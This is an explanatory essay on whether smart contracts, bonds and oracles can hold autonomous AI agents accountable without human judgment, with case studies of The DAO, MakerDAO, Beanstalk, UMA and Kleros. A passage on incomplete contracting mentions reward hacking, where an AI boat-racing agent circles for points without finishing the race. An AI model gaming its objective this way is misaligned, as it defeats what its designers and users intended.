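# Can encoded rules replace human judgment in holding autonomous agents accountable?

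## What it means to write liability into code

Under algorithmic liability, software determines whether someone owes money for a harm and makes the payment. Some designers want to apply it to autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step actions with tools or money without a person approving each step. In the usual design, the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) would lock up a sum in advance as a bond. A program would compare the agent's actions with a rule and, if the agent broke the rule, pay the victim from the bond without involving a judge or insurance adjuster. Blockchains have run the components of such schemes with real money since 2015, so their track record can be examined.

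In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave away its entire holding of a joke token. An OpenAI employee had set up the agent with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and, according to the news site ForkLog, the task of turning it into $1 million. Strangers then created the token, named it after the agent, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for a few hundred dollars to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent all its tokens instead of a small tip. They were worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the agent's own account, as relayed in Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). According to *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026), the agent sent a thousand times the intended amount.

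That loss came out of the agent's own wallet. Had the tokens belonged to a customer, the customer would probably have struggled to recover the loss. Finder read the disclosures of five US platforms that offer AI trading agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. The agent cannot be made to pay either, because software has no legal personality under US law. As PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, a court has to find a user, a developer or a platform to hold liable instead.

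Now suppose the operator had posted a $250,000 bond under the rule "no transfer above $1,000 to an address the customer has not approved". A program could read the amount and the recipient from the ledger and compensate the customer within minutes. It would do the same if the customer had phoned the operator and asked for the transfer, or if the recipient's address secretly belonged to the customer, who would then have both the tokens and the compensation from the bond.

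### The jobs inside accountability

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes accountability as a right to hold others to standards, judge whether they met them, and impose sanctions if they did not. It adds that those judging need information. Accountability therefore involves four jobs: setting a standard, establishing what happened, judging whether it breached the standard, and imposing a consequence. In the example program, the $1,000 cap is the standard, the ledger entry establishes what happened, a comparison of two numbers determines whether there was a breach, and the payout is the consequence.

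Applying the cap seems easy because whoever drafted it did the hard thinking beforehand. Under a standard like "take reasonable care with the customer's money", people do that thinking later, once somebody knows what went wrong.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* treats accountability as centrally a matter of the actor explaining and justifying its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions before it passes judgement. An encoded rule is a program that applies itself, with no official deciding whether it applies, and it has no such step. This may matter little when an agent breaches a spending cap, but judging a trade that lost money depends mostly on the explanation for it.

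Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which works after an action, from checks that stop the action beforehand. A wallet that refuses any transfer above $1,000 is a check, while a program that allows the transfer and then takes the bond is an accountability mechanism. Discussions of smart contracts tend to confuse the two, partly because a few lines of code can do either, but blocking some payments doesn't compensate anyone for one that got through.

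A fifth job is correcting errors. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* lists correcting the actor's decision as one possible outcome. A system that punishes automatically needs a way to correct its own decisions too, because the rule may be badly drafted, the recorded fact may be false, or the program may have a bug. Courts have appeals for this. In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, the law professor Kolber coined the term "artificial responsibility" for what happens without such a remedy, when machines have the power to control important matters and people have little chance to veto or take back that control. In his account, a machine can have a great deal of artificial responsibility without any intelligence, and his main example is the blockchain.

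### Blockchains, validators and final payments

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, usually with no bank, company or government in charge. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, states that nobody can change a published transaction while the network operates normally, which is the property that matters most here. Ethereum, launched in 2015, is the blockchain discussed most often below, and its coin is ether.

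A payment starts when a user signs it with a private key, a secret number that proves control of an address. It then goes to the validators, who run the computers that agree on which transactions the blockchain accepts. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes the procedure. Each validator deposits 32 ether. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block, a batch of transactions. Other validators re-run those transactions and vote on whether the result is valid. A block is final once validators holding two-thirds of all deposited ether have backed it through two rounds of voting, which takes about 15 minutes according to *Single slot finality*, another page of the documentation.

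To replace a final block, an attacker needs validators holding two-thirds of the deposited ether to vote for a rival history. Validators holding two-thirds have already voted for the existing one, so validators holding at least a third of the total must have voted for both (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). The signatures on these contradictory votes are public, and the protocol automatically destroys the deposits of the validators who signed them, a penalty called slashing.

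A mistaken payment stays where it went because no clerk has the authority to send it back. Under the ordinary rules, only the recipient can return it. But participants can adopt a fork, a change to the blockchain's rules or history that takes effect when enough of them accept it. In *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler*, Abraham, Buterin (a founder of Ethereum) and Zanolini (2025) argue that "absolute finality exists only at the social layer", meaning that a payment is permanent as long as the community goes on treating that version of the ledger as the real one. The older the payment, the less likely participants are to adopt a fork that reverses it.

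A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves assets according to its code. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, was using the term by the mid-1990s, and his essay *Smart Contracts* describes the vending machine as their primitive ancestor, since it takes coins and hands over goods without a shopkeeper. In the same essay he wrote, "No use of artificial intelligence is implied." Once a smart contract is on the blockchain, nobody can edit it unless its makers built in a way to do so.

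Most things people trade on Ethereum are built on smart contracts. A token is a unit in a smart contract's list of how many each address holds. A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The stablecoins that matter here have an issuer behind the code, a company that has an office and a bank account and promises to redeem them. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money in smart contracts and votes on how to spend it, typically with votes in proportion to the tokens each member holds.

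### A sale with no referee

*Safe Remote Purchases*, a teaching example in the manual for the smart contract language Vyper, is a small escrow contract that shows how much of this mechanism works and where its limits are. Suppose the contract handles the sale of a $100 item.

1. The seller creates the contract and locks $200 in it. Until a buyer turns up, the seller can cancel and take the money back.
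2. The buyer sends $200, which is the price plus a $100 deposit. The contract checks the amount, records the buyer's address and closes the exit. It now holds $400.
3. The seller ships the item.
4. The buyer calls a function named "received". The contract checks that the call comes from the buyer's address, returns $100 to the buyer and sends $300 to the seller.

The seller ends up $100 richer and the buyer has the item. Everybody's deposit is back, and no third party has charged a fee.

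Step 3, however, appears nowhere in the code. The contract can check only whether the buyer has confirmed delivery. It has no refund function, so if the parcel never comes, the $400 stays locked even if both sides want to undo the sale. Whether or not anything arrived, a buyer who confirms gets $100 back and a buyer who refuses gets nothing, so a seller who ships an empty box can hope that a buyer who cares only about money will confirm.

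*Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) shows that better coding will not remove the difficulty. In a popular design, buyer and seller both report whether the goods arrived, and the contract destroys all the deposits if the reports disagree. On a blockchain, one report arrives first. This undermines the defenders' argument that each side will tell the truth because it expects the other to, since that argument assumes simultaneous reports. With a price of x and a buyer's deposit of 2x, a seller who has shipped nothing can immediately report "delivered". The buyer then loses x by going along with the lie and 2x by telling the truth.

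Sealing the reports cryptographically until both are in does not help. Sealing works in an auction because bidders want their bids hidden, but the dishonest seller wants the buyer to know his report and can post him a letter with proof of it in place of the goods. Goharshady shows that if both sides are rational, every escrow contract for physical goods either allows extortion or needs a third party. "Rational" here means maximising the payoff from this one deal, and plenty of people would give up $100 to punish a cheat. Still, most merchants would not choose a payment system that depends on spite. Goharshady reports that people on Ethereum use escrows with a trusted third party more often than the two-party kind, presumably because a human can then resolve disputes. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for jobs done by AI agents, similarly gives an evaluator the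 sole power to mark a job as completed.

### Two meanings of "code is law"

People who defend encoded rules often cite the phrase "code is law", which has had two nearly opposite meanings. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, made it famous with his essay *Code Is Law* (Harvard Magazine, 2000). He argued that software regulates behaviour online much as statutes do offline. In one of his examples, an identification system can certify that a visitor is an adult and reveal nothing else, or it can disclose the visitor's name, address and citizenship along with their age. Whoever writes the system makes that choice for everybody. "People choose how the code does these things," Lessig wrote, and he concluded that the public should question the design of software as it questions the acts of a legislature.

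Early Ethereum users adopted the phrase as a slogan. Myers, in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, finds this understandable, because a contract that runs independently of human control makes code into law more literally than an internet protocol does. This view leads easily to the norm that whatever the code permits is legitimate. *The unbearable memeness of being* (2019), a trade-press commentary in The Block, dismissed that reading as taking the phrase out of context, and the text of the original essay seems to support this objection.

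Purists applied the norm in 2016, after someone drained more than $50 million from an investment fund named The DAO through a bug in its smart contract. They held that the taker had only used the terms on offer. Kolber (2018), in *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility*, argues that the code never contained the parties' whole agreement, so it cannot settle whether anyone should have intervened. *We need to stop confusing code for law*, an article from the law firm Winston & Strawn, argues that lawyers and legislators make a similar mistake when they treat what a blockchain can do as a source of legal rights.

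On Lessig's reading, programmers who write code that decides who pays for an agent's mistakes are legislating, and other people ought to have a say in it. The slogan's reading eliminates the fifth job, because it implies that no result the code produces can be an error.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Proposals for algorithmic liability can rest on either of two claims. The strong claim is that encoded rules replace human judgment, so that nobody needs to decide anything once a rule is written well enough. Raskin (2017) describes this ambition in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, writing that automation secures performance, "for better or worse, by excising human discretion from contract execution". The weak claim is that encoded rules handle routine cases and pass the rest on to people. Szabo (1997) is closer to the weak claim in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public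 Networks*, where he promises protection for "many algorithmically specifiable relationships", and only as far as the specification is complete.

Even the weak claim has a difficulty, because something has to recognise which cases are routine. Lobstar Wilde's quarter-million-dollar blunder appeared on the ledger as a valid transfer with a correct signature, like millions of others. A system that passes hard cases on to people needs either a program that can spot them or a person who complains in time and someone to hear the complaint.

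Blockchains are a good place to test both claims. Real money is at stake, so people have had strong reasons to attack the rules and to defend them. Transactions are public, so anyone can check when funds moved and between which addresses, though not who owned the addresses or what the owners had promised each other. Many of the builders also wanted to do without officials. In BREAKER's interview *The Authors of “Blockchain and the Law”*, the legal scholar Aaron Wright describes the aim as "creating order without law", with the rules in software and no state bureaucracy to administer them. If human judgment returned even among people who had set out to exclude it, that is stronger evidence against the strong claim than its return at a bank would be.

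The evidence is limited because most of it concerns contracts and human traders. The people in those disputes had mostly chosen to use the software, could in principle have read the code, and lost assets that were already on the ledger. An AI agent can harm someone who never agreed to any contract, in ways that no ledger records.

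## How encoded rules fail when followed exactly

The bond program described earlier would compensate a customer for a transfer that the customer had phoned the operator to request. The code correctly applies the rule, but whoever wrote the rule never thought about phone calls. Lawyers and economists studied such gaps in rules for decades before anyone put rules on a blockchain, and their work helps to predict which rules will still work when automated.

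### Why drafters leave gaps

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates might not be. Hart thought every general rule has doubtful cases like this at its edges, and he called this feature "open texture".

Encoding a rule precisely can settle whether it applies to a case without showing whether it should. A programmer could define a vehicle as any object with a motor and more than two wheels, and the program would return a yes or a no for everything that came through the park gate. Hart's main argument was that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. That would be true even if words were perfectly precise. Suppose a child arrives with an electric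 toy car. The council banned vehicles to keep the park quiet, and it never weighed quiet against children's play. The programmer's definition covers the toy car anyway, and so settles a question that nobody has considered. Hart described drafters who do this as settling issues "in the dark".

Hart thought that fixed rules suit some conduct. So few circumstances excuse killing that lawmakers can ban it and list the exceptions. Fixed rules also work where people mainly need to agree on something, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ethereum's ban on voting for two rival histories is also a good candidate for a fixed rule, since an honest validator has no reason to do it. But too many circumstances affect what counts as careful driving for lawmakers to list them, so the law requires "reasonable care" and courts decide what that meant in each case.

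Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares fixed rules with standards like "reasonable care" by their cost. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, both for the adjudicator and for anyone trying to work out what they may do. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when cases are frequent and alike. For example, if a rule costs $100,000 to draft and $1 per case to apply, while a standard costs $5,000 to draft and $2,000 per case, the rule becomes cheaper at the 48th case. If the cases differ so much that each needs its own rule, the drafting cost recurs with every case and the standard is cheaper.

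Software can apply a rule with almost no effort, which strengthens the argument for rules. It also lets people test a rule before they act. Kaplow counts easy advance knowledge as an advantage, because people who can readily find out what a rule requires are more likely to follow it. On a blockchain, such testing also helps attackers. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on blockchain financial services, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) list private simulation of any transaction among an attacker's standard capabilities. Rare cases seem safe to ignore if they are weighed by how often they occur. But when a rule protects money, people search for a rare case and exploit it repeatedly until the money is gone.

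Economists found the same gaps in contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal, but they cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later ash turns out to matter, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal. The plant has no good alternative, so the mine can charge a lot to switch to cleaner coal. In 1983, Hart and Sanford Grossman realised that the critical question about such a contract is who has the right to decide the things it leaves out. They concluded that the owner of the asset has that right. If the plant had bought the mine, it could have ordered cleaner coal.

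A smart contract has gaps too, but often nobody has the authority to fill them. The code carries out any instruction it does not forbid, so in practice whoever finds a gap first decides what happens.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI. A designer gives an AI system a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. The formula leaves things out for much the same reasons that a contract does. The designer did not think of them, found them too much work to specify, or had no way to measure them. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles hitting the targets that earned points, without ever finishing the race.

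Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human mover on the same terms walks around the vase, even though her contract says nothing about vases. She knows she might have to pay for the breakage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Courts and customs supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human aims will need similar outside support. They add that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting a judge with better information to complete it later.

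Smart contracts are designed to work without most of this support. Levy, in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objects that they concentrate on the technical form of a contract and neglect the social setting in which people use it, including the many terms that nobody meant to enforce formally. An AI agent's objective can omit the vase, and so can the encoded rule that is supposed to punish the agent.

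Penalising only what a program can read can also distort how operators direct their effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a result from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives on a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation. By the same reasoning, an operator who stands to lose a bond for breaching a transfer cap will take great care to stay under the cap and perhaps less care over whether the transfers make sense.

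### The DAO and the order of two steps

The DAO, the investment fund that someone drained in 2016, had raised over $150 million from more than 11,000 people, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*. A member who wanted to leave could call a function named "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new fund known as a child DAO. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced what went wrong with it. In simplified form, the function did three things in this order:

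1. It calculated the member's share from their recorded balance and moved that much ether to the child DAO.
2. It sent the member any reward due to them.
3. It set their balance to zero.

When an Ethereum contract sends ether to an address that holds another program, the payment can trigger that program. The attacker's program responded to the payment in step 2 by calling split again. Step 3 had not happened yet, so the contract read the same balance and moved the same share a second time. It then paid the reward again, which triggered a third round, and so on.

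A member entitled to 100 ether could take 3,000 in thirty rounds, roughly the limit on how deeply the calls could nest. Step 3 would then have wiped the balance, but the attacker transferred the membership tokens to a second account just before the wipe and started again from there. If the contract had zeroed the balance before paying out, the second call would have moved nothing.

The attacker took about 3.6 million ether. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that this was worth more than $60 million, about a third of the fund.

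Whether it was theft depends on what the members had agreed to. The DAO's terms stated that its code set out the whole agreement and overrode any explanation on the website. Someone claiming to be the attacker relied on these terms in an open letter, saying they had studied the code, found a feature "where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and "rightfully claimed" the money. The letter may be fake. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, thought its cryptographic signature looked wrong. The defence in the Mango Markets prosecution made the same argument years later.

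The argument is hard to answer on the drafters' own terms, because they had disclaimed every source of meaning except the code. But the letter's writer also appeals to the rule's purpose. In the longer copy that a user named substance investor (2016) posted to the nettime mailing list, the writer suggests that The DAO included this feature "to promote decentralization". Nobody can confirm that purpose from how the program runs. If purpose counts, the obvious reply is that nobody sets up an investment fund so that one member can withdraw thirty times their share.

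The attacker could not spend the ether straight away because every child DAO had a waiting period. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, told users that the ether would stay where it was for about 27 days. He described a proposed fork that would freeze it there without reversing any transaction. On 20 July most participants went further and adopted a fork that moved the ether to a recovery address, where the original investors could collect it.

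A minority rejected the change as contrary to the spirit of blockchains and kept running the old version, which became known as Ethereum Classic (Grimmelmann, 2019, *All smart contracts are ambiguous*). The attacker's withdrawal still stands on that ledger.

Some of the objectors had lost money themselves. One of them, Ou in *Contracts, Code, and Complexity*, held DAO tokens but preferred that the attacker keep her ether. She had accepted the risk of losing it, she wrote, but "I did not sign up for third-party adjudication." This is probably the best case for leaving the code alone, because people who know that nobody will intervene can price the risk and decide whether to take it. Kolber, whom Grimmelmann quotes, answers that anyone who agreed to follow the code in a broad sense had also agreed to the possibility of a fork, since participants could always adopt one.

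Grimmelmann points out that the DAO's terms referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", a phrase that since July 2016 has fitted two ledgers with different histories. The clause that made the code supreme therefore could not settle which ledger's code applied. He compares the split to an upgrade of the programming language Python, which can stop a program from working even though nobody has edited it. What a program does depends on the system that executes it, and people choose which version of that system to use.

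A community that had built its network to run without officials therefore overruled a contract within five weeks of the attack. The DAO's size was probably a major reason. The fund had attracted nearly 14% of all the ether in existence, so its failure threatened everybody on the network. Someone who loses $5,000 to a similar bug has no realistic hope of a fork.

### MakerDAO's zero bids

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum. A borrower locks ether in a smart contract as collateral and receives dai, a stablecoin backed by such collateral and not issued by a company. In early 2020 the ether had to be worth at least 150% of the debt. If its value fell below that, the contract auctioned the ether to recover the debt plus a 13% penalty and returned the rest to the borrower. An auction closed after ten minutes without a better bid.

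A borrower might owe 10,000 dai against ether whose value has fallen to $14,900. In an ordinary auction, bidders would pay 11,300 dai for most of the ether, and the borrower would get back the rest, worth about $3,600.

On 12 March 2020, as investors panicked over the coronavirus, ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day. Thousands of loans fell below the threshold at once. Fees shot up because Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions at a time and gives priority to those that pay the most. Most bidders in these auctions were automated programs. Many still had fee settings from calmer days, so their bids sat in the queue, and others ran out of dai. A few bidders discovered they had no competition and offered zero. The contract accepted their bids and transferred the ether ten minutes later. More than a third of the auctions in that episode ended this way, and the winners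 took about $8.3 million of ether for nothing.

The borrower in the example would have got no ether back, and the 10,000 dai would still have been in circulation with no collateral backing it. The shortfall across the whole system was more than 5 million dai, which MakerDAO covered by creating and auctioning new units of MKR, its governance voting token.

MakerDAO's auction did what its designers intended, which was to sell the ether to the highest bidder, whereas the DAO's contract did something its programmers plainly did not intend. But MakerDAO's designers had assumed that competing bidders would be able to reach the auction, and the code did not include that condition. A human auctioneer who received a single bid of zero for a house would stop the sale without looking for a clause that allowed it. The designers could easily have added a minimum price to the contract if they had foreseen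 what happened that day.

MKR holders lengthened the bidding window to six hours soon afterwards, and in 2021 they moved to auctions in which the price starts high and falls. In September 2020, they also voted against compensating the borrowers. MKR holders would have paid for any compensation, so they had a financial stake in deciding whether the system had made a mistake.

### A borrowed majority at Beanstalk

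The usual answer to gaps like these is to let people change the rules. Many blockchain projects encode that power too. Token holders vote on proposals, and the contract carries out the ones that pass. But this procedure is another encoded rule and has its own gaps. H. L. A. Hart noticed a similar problem in law, where the rules for interpreting unclear rules are also written in general terms and need interpretation themselves.

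Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a stablecoin, gave depositors votes based on their deposits. Under its emergency procedure, a two-thirds majority could pass a proposal and execute it immediately, provided the proposal had been public for a day.

In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal whose code would send Beanstalk's assets to the proposer, along with another that would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. About a day later, the attacker took out flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Zhou and colleagues explain that the lender needs no security because the loan does not go ahead unless it is repaid. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in stablecoins, converted it into tokens that Beanstalk accepted, and deposited them, which gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker then triggered the emergency procedure, received the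 assets, withdrew the deposit, and repaid the loans, all in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million at pre-attack prices, and the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

The contract counted the votes correctly. Weighting votes by deposit makes sense if large depositors have the most to lose from a bad decision, but that assumption fails when a depositor can withdraw right after voting. In Oliver Hart's theory, the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out, so the person who decides also lives with the result. Someone who votes with a flash loan gets the right to decide without having to live with the result.

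The one-day wait was supposed to give people time to object, but it began when the proposal was published, and the votes were needed only when it was executed. Anyone watching during that day would have seen a proposal with almost no support. Counting only votes held before the proposal was published would have blocked the attack, and other projects were already doing this in 2022. The attacker still had to leave the proposal public for a full day, and nobody who read it in that time managed to stop the theft.

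### Would better checking help?

A defender of encoded rules can say that these systems were young and that competent reviewers would have caught the mistakes. The DAO case partly supports this reply. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on the day of the attack, noted that this type of flaw was well known and that an earlier audit of Ethereum's virtual machine had identified it.

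The DAO's developers knew about the pattern and had corrected it in the function that pays out rewards, but the update had not yet taken effect. Daian found that the updated version was still open to attack, because the corrected function could be combined with the split function. He suggested that reviewers tend to check functions one at a time and assume that a call to a safe function is safe.

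Zhou and colleagues offer the best numbers on auditing, in which a developer pays specialists to look for flaws in a contract. Their study covers 181 incidents between April 2018 and April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. Attackers hit 23 of 563 audited protocols, or 4.1%, and 33 of 213 unaudited ones, or 15.5%. ("Protocol" here means a financial service that runs on smart contracts.)

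Audits probably contribute something to a gap as large as almost four to one, but nobody assigned them at random. Teams that pay for an audit may also hire better programmers, write more tests and copy designs that have already survived for years, which would make their protocols safer even if the auditors found nothing. The comparison could also understate what audits achieve, if audited protocols hold more money and therefore attract more skilled attackers. A protocol that has been running for three years has also had more chances to be attacked than one that opened last month. Counting attacked protocols also doesn't measure how much each one lost.

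An audit covers only one version of the code. The audit firm Omniscia had reviewed Beanstalk, but said after the attack that the developers had added the vulnerable code after its review. Sorting protocols into audited and unaudited could easily misclassify such a case.

Many attacks also begin outside the contract that an auditor reads. Zhou and colleagues separate coding mistakes, such as the one that allowed repeated withdrawals from The DAO, from flaws in a protocol's design, whose exploitation can look more like financial market manipulation. The most frequent type of incident in their data, at 15%, is the price oracle attack, in which the attacker exploits the prices that a contract relies on. A contract with no coding mistakes can still lend far too much against collateral whose price someone has briefly inflated. They found that few academic papers dealt with this type of attack.

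Formal verification, the most demanding kind of checking, means writing down a property that the program should have, called a specification, and proving mathematically that the program has it. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. For The DAO, one suitable property would have been "no member can ever withdraw more than their share". An attempt to prove this would have failed at the order of steps 2 and 3, pointing to the bug.

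For MakerDAO, the natural property to prove is that when an auction closes, the ether goes to the highest bidder. That was true of every auction won with a zero bid on 12 March. MakerDAO's developers had formally verified core contracts before releasing the system in November 2019, four months before the crash. Likewise, one could have proved that Beanstalk's emergency procedure never executed a proposal without two-thirds of the votes. A proof shows that the code matches the specification, so it is still valid if the specification leaves out the frozen bidders or the borrowed votes.

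A better specification could require that no auction close below 80% of the market price. Proving that property would have prevented the contract from giving ether away for free, but someone would also have had to decide what happens when no bid reaches 80%. The contract could keep the ether and wait, but people who held dai would carry the risk if the price kept falling. It could return the ether to the borrower, which would leave the debt unsecured. It could also require MKR holders to make up the difference immediately. A proof cannot establish which option is right, because they differ on who should bear the loss. As with H. L. A. Hart's toy car, the drafters' aim stays unsettled until somebody confronts the case. Verification can still help, because people who have to write down a precise property sometimes notice that they have not decided what they want.

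Every new condition also needs information. A floor of 80% works only if the contract has access to the market price, and excluding borrowed tokens from a vote requires data on who has borrowed. On 12 March the price was moving by several per cent within minutes.

On the day of The DAO attack, Buterin warned programmers about repeated calls. To allow for mistakes that nobody would catch, he also told them to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million, at least until the community had more experience or better tools, unless the community could easily repair the system with a fork. Six years later, Beanstalk's contracts lost about eighteen times that limit.

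## How contested facts are settled on a blockchain

A price floor in MakerDAO's auctions would require a market price, and an escrow contract requires confirmation that a parcel arrived, but a smart contract cannot look up either. Validators re-run every transaction and must all get the same result. If a contract could open a news site, one validator might read "talks continue" while another, running it twenty seconds later, read "deal signed". *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives this as the reason smart contracts have no direct access to outside information.

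Somebody therefore has to send the fact to the contract in a transaction. Validators can then agree that a certain address reported "deal signed", but their agreement doesn't establish that anyone signed a deal. A mechanism for supplying such facts is called an oracle. An oracle for prices can run almost unattended, because a service such as Chainlink can collect quotes from many computers and combine them. But no feed of numbers can show whether a freelancer did the work properly, so an oracle for questions like that has to rely on people.

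UMA and Kleros do this in different ways. Recourse, a liability system for AI agents that a later section examines, uses both mechanisms.

### UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA is best known for settling bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Users trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Each market has a rule in ordinary English for what counts as the event. A smart contract holds the money and can't pay anyone until it receives a yes or a no.

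UMA's oracle is optimistic, which means that it accepts a bonded claim as true unless someone disputes it within a set time. On Polymarket it works like this:

1. A proposer submits an outcome and locks a bond. The traders' site NexusFi puts the bond at $750 on most markets.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the claim by locking a bond of the same size.
3. If nobody does, the claim becomes final and the contract pays the holders of the winning shares.
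4. A first dispute restarts the process with a new proposal. A second one sends the question to a vote.
5. Holders of UMA's token vote in proportion to their tokens. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and the whole vote takes two to four days.
6. The losing side of the dispute forfeits its bond. Voters in the minority forfeit some of their tokens to voters in the majority.

Voting is slow and expensive, but the threat of it is supposed to keep proposers honest so that most questions never go to a vote.

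UMA's managers have increased human control. In 2025 they restricted proposals to approved addresses but left disputes open to everyone. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports a complaint that inexperienced proposers had often submitted outcomes too early, losing their bonds and delaying markets by up to four days. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, administrators can also adjust the bond and the challenge window for each question.

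Few participants now do the first round of fact-finding. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) traces 66% of the proposals it examined from September 2025 to a single address, and 45% of those from November. It also finds that the first proposal matched the eventual result about 99.8% of the time. An undisputed proposal automatically becomes the result, so the two can differ only when somebody objects. The high match rate therefore means that challengers rarely overturned a proposal, but it doesn't measure how many false proposals went unchallenged, which depends on whether checking them was worth anyone's time.

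### When a challenge pays

Suppose a proposer locks a bond of b, and a challenger must lock g times as much. Inspecting the claim costs the challenger c, and the claim is false with probability p. For simplicity, assume that the voters are always right and that the winner takes the loser's whole bond.

A challenger who inspects the claim and disputes it gains b if the claim is false, loses g × b if it is true, and pays c either way. The challenge at least breaks even if

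p × b − (1 − p) × g × b − c ≥ 0

Dividing by b and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ (g + c/b) / (1 + g)

On Polymarket the two bonds are equal, so g = 1. If an inspection costs $50, perhaps an hour of a competent person's time, and the bond is $500, the threshold is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, so a challenge pays if the claim is more than 55% likely to be false. With a bond of $20, the threshold is (1 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75, which is higher than any probability can be. Even someone certain that the claim was false would spend $50 to win $20, so nobody motivated by the bond will check small claims.

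The formula is slightly pessimistic because it assumes the challenger disputes the claim regardless of the inspection's result. If a $50 inspection gives a definite answer, the challenger can dispute only false claims and needs only p ≥ c/b. That threshold is 0.1 for the $500 bond, which is much easier to meet, but 2.5 for the $20 bond, so small claims still go unchecked.

People with money at stake have another reason to check claims. Suppose a trader will lose $10,000 if a false claim stands. Under the first version of the formula, with the $20 bond, the trader should dispute any claim with more than about a 0.7% chance of being false. An optimistic oracle can therefore work well for a popular betting market, where thousands of people have a reason to read the rule closely.

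It would work less well for small harms by an AI agent. A customer who has lost $30 and faces the same $20 bonds and $50 inspection cost would break even only if certain of winning. If the operator's claim that nothing went wrong stood unless disputed, most such customers would sensibly let it stand. A larger bond increases the reward for a successful challenge, but it also increases the amount a customer must put up before objecting.

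### Jurors drawn by lot

Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2019, gives each dispute to a small jury. People who want to serve lock Kleros tokens in one of several specialised courts. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative* (2022) describes how a dispute from an online marketplace would proceed. The buyer, for example, presses a button to open a case and pays the jurors' fees into a contract. The parties then have a period in which to submit evidence. The protocol draws jurors at random, and they read the evidence and the court's instructions on how to assess it before voting.

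A juror's chance of selection is proportional to the number of tokens they have locked, and one person can hold more than one seat. In *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, Gangemi and Manzano Kharman (2023) add that a party who ignores the case loses automatically. If both parties respond, each pays a fee, and only the winner's is refunded.

Jurors who vote with the majority split the fees, plus the stakes of any jurors who don't. Suppose three jurors each have $50 at risk and the fees come to $30. If all three agree, each earns $10. If two vote for the buyer and one for the seller, the two split $80 and the third loses $50.

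A party who dislikes the verdict can pay for an appeal. Each appeal panel has 2N + 1 jurors, where N is the size of the previous panel, so a panel of 3 is followed by panels of 7, 15 and 31. Bribing a majority becomes more expensive each time. Larger panels may also be more accurate, but only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, as Schuh (2026) explains in *Accord* using Condorcet's jury formula. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of a three-person panel is right 65% of the time, and a majority of a fifteen-person panel 79% of the time. If each juror has only a 40% chance, the figures fall to 35% and 21%, so an appeal makes a wrong verdict more likely.

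Jurors who have all read the same misleading evidence don't make independent errors either, so fifteen of them may be little better than three. Schuh, who is proposing a rival to Kleros, concedes that "no mechanism whatsoever creates competence."

### Why paying for agreement need not pay for truth

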